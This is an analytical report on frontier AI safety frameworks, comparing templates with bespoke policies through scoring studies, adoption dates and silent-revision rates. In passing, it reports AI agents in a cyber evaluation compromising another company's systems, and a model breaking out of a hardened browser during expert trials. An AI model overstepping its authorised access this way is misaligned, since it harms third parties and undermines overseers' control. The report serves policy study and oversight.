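# Standard templates versus bespoke documents for frontier AI safety commitments

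## Safety frameworks and what could be made uniform in them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. The risks these frameworks cover could cause harm on a very large scale. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or its developer might lose control of it.

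Companies have mostly written bespoke safety frameworks, each with its own structure, definitions and commitments. One alternative is a template, a model text with fixed headings or wording and blanks for the company to fill. Another is a menu, a small set of standard policies or clauses from which a company chooses one and names its choice. Either could make the commitments easier to compare and enforce, but either could also lead companies to fill in forms without changing their practices.

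### From a threshold to a decision

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. If a model shows a stated dangerous ability, the company will put safeguards in place, and if it cannot, it will stop. The level of ability that triggers this promise is called a capability threshold. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares such thresholds with the number of hot days that make a heatwave, since in both cases someone has to decide in advance where to draw a line on a continuum. Most frameworks also set rules on when and how to test, who decides, who checks, and how the company may change the document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, covers twelve published frameworks. All twelve contain safeguards on deployment, but only nine have capability thresholds and eight have conditions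 for halting development.

OpenAI's release of its Astra model in 2026 shows how the parts of a safety framework are used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without a person's help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

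On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two new ones. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold.

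The safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions and added monitors that halt unauthorised actions. OpenAI judged that these safeguards lowered the risk enough to release Astra, its first model at the Critical level, on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

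The 2025 text leaves a gap at the point of that decision, because it contains no Critical standard for safeguards, only an instruction to halt until there is one. OpenAI therefore had to work out which safeguards would suffice when it already had the model, and then judge the result itself. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees. An outsider could compare the reported tests with the threshold, but could not have told from the document which safeguards would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that the safeguards sections specify no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, not because of the threshold but because AI agents running a cyber evaluation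 had compromised another company's systems. By August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Where the documents came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023 and discussed it with several other parties. Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind, effective 19 September. A week later came the public proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which asks for five things:

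- limits: the observed abilities that would make it unsafe to go on scaling up;
- protections: the measures the company needs in order to contain the risk;
- evaluation: procedures for catching early warning signs;
- response: readiness to pause if protections fall behind;
- accountability: ways for others to verify and criticise what the company does, and some control over changes to the policy itself.

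METR supplied sample language for safety policies, so something close to a template existed almost from the beginning. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within months, and that third parties would then compare and stress-test the policies, leading to better ones. It did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks, and saw such commitments partly as practice for later rules.

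Governments gave the practice a common outline at the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, with sixteen companies as the first signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories commit to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also commit to assign responsibilities and resources, to be open about how they carry out the commitments, and to explain how outsiders are involved. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France.

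The Seoul text lets companies set their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A threshold can be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. One company can therefore keep the pledge by measuring what its model can do, and another by estimating how likely a disaster is.

### Layout, definitions and substance

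Safety frameworks can be made uniform at three levels of depth. Two frameworks share a layout if they have the same headings. They share definitions if a threshold or a test means the same thing in both. They share substance if the same level of danger triggers the same safeguard in both.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both have a part on cyber attacks, with a level they call critical and a set of mitigations that follows. Both companies could make the same commitment to apply safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the critical level for cyber capability, but they define that level differently. OpenAI's concerns a model that attacks hardened systems with no human operator. Google DeepMind's, in the wording METR quoted in late 2025, is "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". A model that made human attackers far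 more dangerous but needed their direction at every step could cross Google DeepMind's threshold and stay below OpenAI's.

The consequences differ as well. OpenAI's text calls for a halt to development until a Critical standard for safeguards exists. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), deployment safeguards against misuse are "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development", although the company must also judge the security around the model adequate.

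Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show how much can vary under a single heading. These are five of them as METR quoted them in December 2025:

| Company | Whom the model helps | Compared with what | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
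| Amazon | A non-expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated in the threshold | Significant help in making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
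| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted queries on an internal test |

The third column probably matters more than it seems to. OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, while Amazon's rises as publicly available tools improve, so a model of constant ability could be above Amazon's threshold one year and below it the next. The terms for harm also have no settled meaning. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A California law sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people or one billion dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same phrase in what the company calls its plain meaning, giving existential threats as an example but no number. Its 2023 policy specified thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

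A bespoke document fixes nothing in advance at any of the three depths (layout, definitions and substance), though companies do borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that two of its report types parallel Anthropic's and that its criteria for choosing risks were partly influenced by Meta's. How much a template standardises depends on how much of it is already filled in. A template with only headings standardises layout. Adding a glossary and named tests also standardises definitions, and a full template, with the thresholds and safeguards already written in, standardises substance as well. With a menu, the company chooses among options whose definitions and substance are fixed. A reader who knows the menu can learn most of the policy from the name of the chosen option, provided the company has not attached exceptions.

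The Seoul commitments standardise roughly the layout of safety frameworks. Ministers at the same summit aimed to standardise more than layout, and 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees growing agreement on the high-level structure of frameworks but significant variation in how companies implement them. It argues that harmonising implementation would allow meaningful comparison.

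Another argument for common substance concerns competition between developers. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally because, it argues, if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind likewise writes that some mitigations reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. If they are right, solving this problem requires common safeguards and some assurance that other developers are keeping to them, which common headings do not provide.

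### What a template might improve or spoil

Comparability is the degree to which a reader can tell how two companies' commitments differ in substance. Accountability is outsiders' ability to determine whether a company kept a commitment and to impose a consequence if it did not. Box-ticking is meeting the form of a requirement without the conduct it was supposed to produce. A change that helps with one of these can make another worse.

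xAI's framework has a bespoke commitment that scores well on half of accountability and badly on comparability. The company will deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone able to run the test could establish whether xAI kept to that. Few other companies use such figures, however, so there is little to set it beside. It is also not much of a limit, since a model that lies 49 times in 100 passes.

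A template could include a compulsory heading, "Conditions for halting development". Companies that had left the subject out would have to write something or leave a visible blank, and the documents would be easier to compare. But a company could fill the section with a vague sentence, and a reader who counts completed headings would rate it the same as a precise one. A company might even replace its own specific promise with weaker standard wording, which would leave outsiders less to hold it to.

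Even without a template, Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision added a governance section and a glossary, the sort of thing a template would call for. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the revision an improvement overall, but it found the governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Checks can also confirm that a document exists without judging its quality. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, which by its own terms concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That review can catch a missing report, but catching bad reasoning is left to a separate external review of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company requires only in certain cases.

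### Who reads a framework

How useful a template would be depends on the reader. Regulators want facts that would seem out of place in a public policy. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists the location, ownership and energy source of the computing clusters for a training run, the security steps taken, and the number of weeks that internal and outside testers will have. Regulators also need answers in the terms of their own statutes. Anthropic therefore addresses legal definitions in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European requirements alongside its voluntary policy.

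Auditors need access to the evidence and criteria specific enough that a company could fail them. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a risk report, it gives the reviewers a nearly unredacted copy and asks for public comments within 30 days. Employees need to know who decides and what would count as a breach, because they may be the first to see one. Anthropic gives them a channel for anonymous reports and shares its full risk reports with at least 200 of them. A template written for outsiders would probably serve employees worst, since their questions are about particular teams and job titles.

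Researchers need stable wording and access to old versions of safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* collects successive versions in the hope of "more dialogue, comparison, and critique". Customers need to know which safeguards come with a product and when those safeguards might interrupt it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, and that a task running through its API would stop if the misalignment monitor intervened. Common definitions would help researchers and customers most, because they are the ones who read several companies' documents side by side.

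### What each kind of evidence can show

Side-by-side scores of the frameworks can show how much the documents differ and which promises are absent, but they don't measure what companies do. The record of adoptions and revisions can show whether companies converge unprompted and whether commitments survive once they become burdensome. Draft templates and recent laws show which contents people have managed to standardize and which they have left blank. Theory can explain why a standard text spreads or outlasts a better one, but it can't establish that this will happen among AI companies. Standard contracts in other industries offer a long history to learn from, though a contract has a counterparty who can sue and a voluntary safety framework usually doesn't. Experiments on disclosure forms come closest to isolating the effect of a uniform format on readers. Studies of companies that signed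 common codes provide the most direct evidence about behaviour, but companies choose whether to sign, and those that do may have been different to begin with.

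## Side-by-side scoring of the frameworks

METR compared the twelve bespoke documents by listing nine components a safety framework ought to have and checking which companies included them. Its catalogue of common elements, first published in August 2024 and updated on 9 December 2025, quotes the relevant clauses under each component, company by company. A table shows which policies contain each component, but METR did not score quality.

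All twelve companies wrote something about accountability and about how they would update their policies. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and nine said when or how often they would test. Only seven addressed elicitation, the fewest for any component. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability during a test so that the result is not too low. Altogether, the companies filled 89 of the 108 places in METR's table. Six had all nine components: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, had the fewest, with four.

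By this measure, the companies are already close to a common layout. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks, likewise found similar structures under different names. Anthropic's Capability Thresholds corresponded to Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and OpenAI's High or Critical capabilities.

A framework can count as covering a topic while saying very little about it, though. Amazon and xAI both count as covering the security of model weights. Amazon spends nearly three pages on it and names its encryption standards, while xAI writes that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" against theft by non-state actors, without describing them. Under halting development, METR quotes a Google DeepMind passage that gives examples of when the company would consider the risk of continuing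 acceptable. The passage also allows the company to judge its security adequate on other grounds, and it contains no instruction to halt.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Most companies include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many include the automation of AI research. Cohere instead concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. A reader who found a deployment safeguard in both Cohere's framework and Anthropic's would therefore learn almost nothing from the match.

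### Sixty-five criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is an attempt to measure how much each company has committed to. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion that a company doesn't mention scores 0%, a bare acknowledgement scores 10%, and the remaining steps are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally.

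Comparing documents that share no definitions took a lot of work. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked everything for consistency. They read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores.

The table gives the results by dimension. The peer ceiling in the last column is the score of an imaginary company that has adopted the best provision among the twelve for each criterion.

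| Dimension | What it covers | Highest company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and how each could lead to harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurable thresholds follow | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
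| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the company discloses | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | All four, weighted equally | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They are low partly by design, because the scoring standard comes from industries with decades of practice. The differences between companies are therefore more informative than the distance from 100%.

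The companies lost many marks for discretionary wording, because "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". G42 will ask outside experts for advice on its tests and safeguards, but only "as deemed appropriate". Outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken any of these promises, because a company that does nothing can still claim to be keeping them.

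Other promises depend on what competitors do. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster scenario, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model were equally dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. These conditions also make the frameworks harder to compare, since a reader has to know the state of the whole industry to work out what one company has promised.

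No company gives the probability of severe harm it would accept, even where it defines the harm. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising that outside evaluators could write up their findings without interference. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

### What the peer ceiling measures

Suppose that three companies score 80 and 0, 0 and 80, and 20 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria. Their averages are 40, 40 and 20. The best score on each criterion is 80, so the peer ceiling is 80, which leaves a gap of 40 points above the highest average. If all three had copied the weakest document, the ceiling would be 20 and there would be no gap. A large gap means that the companies are strong in different places, but a small gap doesn't mean that their documents are good.

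Among the twelve real companies, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. (The paper's abstract gives 51%, apparently because its summary uses OpenAI's own 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis. With the 39% in the detailed results, the four dimensions average 54%.)

Different companies' frameworks are strong in different areas. G42 has a management committee for frontier risks and promises annual outside audits. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Naver, a South Korean internet company, will test its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Amazon gives the most detailed account of security, and xAI sets out five concrete steps by which AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues class Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as leading in capability, but companies outside this group got the highest score on 16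 of the 65 criteria.

Supporters of bespoke documents could call this a success. Twelve companies writing their own documents produced provisions that a single drafter in 2023 would probably have missed, so there are now more good ideas to copy than an early template would have produced. Supporters of a template could answer that these ideas have not spread. Many would be easy to copy, at least on paper, but without a common text each company has a few and lacks the rest. The two readings are compatible if a template comes after a period of experiment, and the disagreement is then about whether that period has lasted long enough.

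The scores can't settle this, because they describe the frameworks at roughly one moment and don't show whether good provisions are spreading unaided. Two other things could also explain part of the gap. Taking the highest of twelve scores, 65 times over, tends to select scores that graders mistakenly set too high, so some gap would appear even among equally good documents. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

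The frameworks are public, and METR has already collected the clauses in one place, so ignorance is probably not the main reason companies don't copy them. A company without a risk committee may have decided against one, or may never have considered it a priority. A template would save the company some drafting, but it would probably matter more that readers could see a section left blank.

The case for a template looks strongest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies could borrow many tested practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem may be that companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. A template assembled from existing provisions would be less useful there,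 and it might lead people to treat a weak method as accepted practice.

### Whether graders agree

A template's drafters would need some agreement on what a good framework contains. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to judge this when only four companies had published one. Their rubric has seven criteria, 21 indicators and six grades from A to F:

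- credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it;
- feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and whether the staff responsible have the means to do so;
- transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check.

Alaga and colleagues published only sample grades for imaginary frameworks, but their approach could produce different results from SaferAI's. A company could adopt every recommended practice and still get a poor grade for credibility if the graders doubted that those practices were enough. They even allow that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until someone can formally verify their safety. SaferAI's researchers mainly checked whether a company describes a process. Graders can do this more consistently, but the researchers acknowledge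 that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on a panel of seven outside experts, who graded nine companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the experts evidence on each company. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

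| Company | Components in METR's table (of nine) | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
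| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded |

SaferAI and the panel both graded five companies, and they agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs. The exception is Meta and Google DeepMind, where Meta leads by one point in SaferAI's scores. If risk treatment counted twice in SaferAI's weighting, Google DeepMind would lead instead, by about 22% to 21%.

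This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel decided the grades. The two also judged different texts. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026. By then, Anthropic had replaced that policy with one whose pause commitment the reviewers thought was weaker. The panel's grades also reflect more than the documents. xAI, which has published a framework, received a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies that have not published one, still received a D−, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams.

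AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. They say their own ranking differs because other graders use a wider range of evidence, such as safety research and the reports companies publish with their models. If so, Meta's written commitments score better than its wider record.

Graders can also agree about what is wrong with a particular document. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that xAI had quantitative thresholds but hadn't specified what it would do if a model crossed one. SaferAI scored xAI above the median for identifying and analysing risks but gave it the lowest score, 5%, for treating them.

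However, specialists who read the same documents disagreed on single clauses. METR lists Microsoft among the companies with conditions for halting development and leaves xAI out. On the closest criterion in SaferAI's list, xAI scored 50%, the joint highest, and Microsoft scored 25% at most. But Microsoft writes that "we will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, which seems firmer than xAI's "may". The researchers may have been judging something other than firmness, such as a clear link to a threshold, but a reader who wants to know which companies have promised to stop would still get two different answers.

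Stelling and colleagues found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, and gave a refusal rate above 99% as an example of such a standard. xAI's 1-in-20 limit on answering restricted queries looks like one, though a lax one. Perhaps they counted it as a risk threshold instead. A template with a labelled blank for each kind of number would remove this sort of doubt, though it might not improve the numbers themselves.

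### Promises, conduct and writing to the rubric

xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues mention the episode, but their method gives them no way to deduct marks for it, since they score only what the framework contains. A careful company with a terse document has the opposite problem and scores worse than it deserves.

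The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grades offer a rough check on the frameworks, because they cover tests that companies have carried out rather than promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, though their framework grades ranged from B− to C. Meta and xAI, which had the weaker frameworks of the five, received a D+ and a D− for risk assessment. Among the top three, however, a better framework grade did not come with a better risk assessment grade. The check is limited because the panel still depended on what companies chose to publish and on a survey that only five of the nine answered.

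Public grades are supposed to improve frameworks by giving companies a reputation to protect, but news coverage may dilute this effect. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the overall grades, in which xAI fails alongside DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework.

If the pressure does work, companies may write their frameworks to fit the rubric. SaferAI's researchers attached a suggestion for improvement to each of their 780 scores, so a company that wants a higher score has a list of 65 headings and advice on what to put under each. That is close to a template, and some points are much easier to earn than others. If a company with the median score in every dimension copied only the best governance provisions, its governance score would rise from 20% to 75% and its overall score from about 18% to 32%, just behind OpenAI, without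 any change to its thresholds, tests or safeguards. It would be a real improvement if the company then held the audits and set up the committees, but it would get the same score without doing so.

G42's framework came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's, and SaferAI helped write it. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it doesn't mean they inflated the score, since a document written with help from risk-management specialists should do well on risk-management criteria. But readers can't tell from the score whether G42 manages risk better than Google DeepMind or just had better advice on what to write.

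Companies would find it harder to tailor a framework to the rubric from Alaga and colleagues, because graders have to judge whether the framework would work and whether the company is likely to follow it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that few people could make those judgements credibly and that grades might be inconsistent. They suggest applying the rubric through surveys, structured expert discussions or audits, in which a third party sees confidential information and has access to key staff. Audits are probably the best protection against box-ticking. A company can easily copy NVIDIA's commitment to safety drills into its own framework, but an auditor can ask when the last drill took place.

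## How the frameworks spread and were revised

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023, and by 17 February 2025 eleven more companies had one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of all twelve and is the source of the dates below.

| Company | First framework | Labelled versions by September 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 9 | July 2026 |
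| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 2 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 4 | April 2026 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 2 | July 2026 |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 1 | July 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 2 | April 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 1 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 2 | February 2026 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 1 | February 2025 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | 5 | June 2026 |
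| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 1 | February 2025 |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 1 | February 2025 |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. All of the growth came in fifteen days of February. Zhu still counted twelve companies with a framework in September 2026, so the practice had stopped spreading to new companies.

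Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, sixteen at the summit and four later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in 2026.

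### Imitation, a deadline or coming law

Anthropic credits its own example for the spread of these frameworks. When it released the third version of its policy, it wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how such imitation might work. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

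But the early frameworks may also resemble each other because their authors had the same advisers. METR had discussed the idea with several parties before Anthropic published anything, and the UK government issued a guide to safety processes in 2023. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's, which is firmer evidence of borrowing, though it concerns a revision made in 2025.

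The summit deadline explains the February cluster much better than imitation does. Six companies published in the nine days to 11 February, when the Paris summit closed, and NVIDIA followed six days later. If the twelve frameworks had been evenly spaced, they would have appeared about seven weeks apart. The deadline can't explain the first three frameworks, which came out before the Seoul summit, and it probably doesn't explain Magic's. Magic published in July 2024 and was still not on the list of signatories that AGORA copied that September.

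The pattern of later revisions also fits the deadline explanation. Four of the seven companies that published in February 2025 have never issued a second version, compared with one of the five that published earlier. Some of the four may have written a framework mainly to meet the deadline, although companies further from the frontier may also have had less reason to revise.

No law required any of the twelve first frameworks. The European Union's code of practice came later in 2025, and California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. A company could still have published early to prepare for regulation or to influence it. The effect of law is easier to see in the revisions. xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework two days before California's act took effect, and Microsoft changed its review schedule in 2026 "to align with regulatory obligations".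 Anthropic argues that the voluntary frameworks also influenced the laws.

The dates are therefore good evidence of why most companies published when they did, but they explain little about why the documents look alike. A company rushing to meet a deadline would naturally copy what others had already written. To tell whether companies copied each other or took the same advice, researchers would need to know which phrases the documents share and whom the drafters consulted.

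METR's sample language had been available since 2023, but few companies acted until they had a public date to meet. A template would therefore probably spread faster with a deadline than without one. Even so, about ten months after the Seoul deadline, eight of the twenty signatories were still missing from METR's list of companies with a published framework.

### The silent revision rate

A silent revision is a material change to a safety framework that the company does not identify in its account of the revision. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how common silent revisions are. Zhu's collection holds nine companion documents and 43 framework versions, including files that companies replaced without changing the version number. Seven companies have revised their frameworks at least once, which gives nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710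 commitments across twelve of these pairs.

A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Relocated commitments survive only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

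A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment;
- the threshold or trigger;
- who has to act;
- how strong the obligation is;
- what the company will disclose, and to whom;
- what follows from a given result.

Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts, because such a list defines the scope, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" doesn't. If a change strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu codes it as weakened.

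Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's account of the revision alone.

| Code | What the company told readers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models and put this in its change log |
| Partly announced | Something of this kind changed | Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" |
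| Silent | Nothing about this change | OpenAI reduced a promise of continued research and government access to a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |
| No account | The company published no account at all | xAI, in all four of its revisions |

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, then:

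strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Suppose a company makes 25 material changes. It announces 5, doesn't announce 10, and partly announces 10, meaning it points readers to the right area but leaves them to find the change. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 20/25, or 80%. The lenient rate is 10/25, or 40%. The difference of 40 percentage points is the share of changes that were partly announced.

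Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes. These eight contain 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is 64% on the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 30% on the lenient measure, which counts them as announced. These rates fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu grouped the changes by section and treated a section as announced if the company had identified any change in it.

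Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of 306 cases, or 75%. Leaving out changes that went both ways lowers the share to 70%. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Whether the frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments matter compared with the old ones, which these counts don't measure.

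Companies also disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually mentioned the general area of a weakening, but they left out the weakening itself more often than they left out a strengthening. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide these changes, since people who write change logs may be keener to describe what they have added. The statistical test for the gap under the strict standard also treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.022 suggests.

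### Why a list is worth more than an explanation

A developer can explain a revision at length and candidly without helping readers find the clause that changed. In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels. One level had concerned AI that speeds up AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version uses "historical rates" for the comparison and omits the 2x figure, although readers of the announcement would probably have expected a more precise definition.

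Readers can check each entry in a list of changes against the text. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, is more thorough because the company doesn't have to decide which changes to include.

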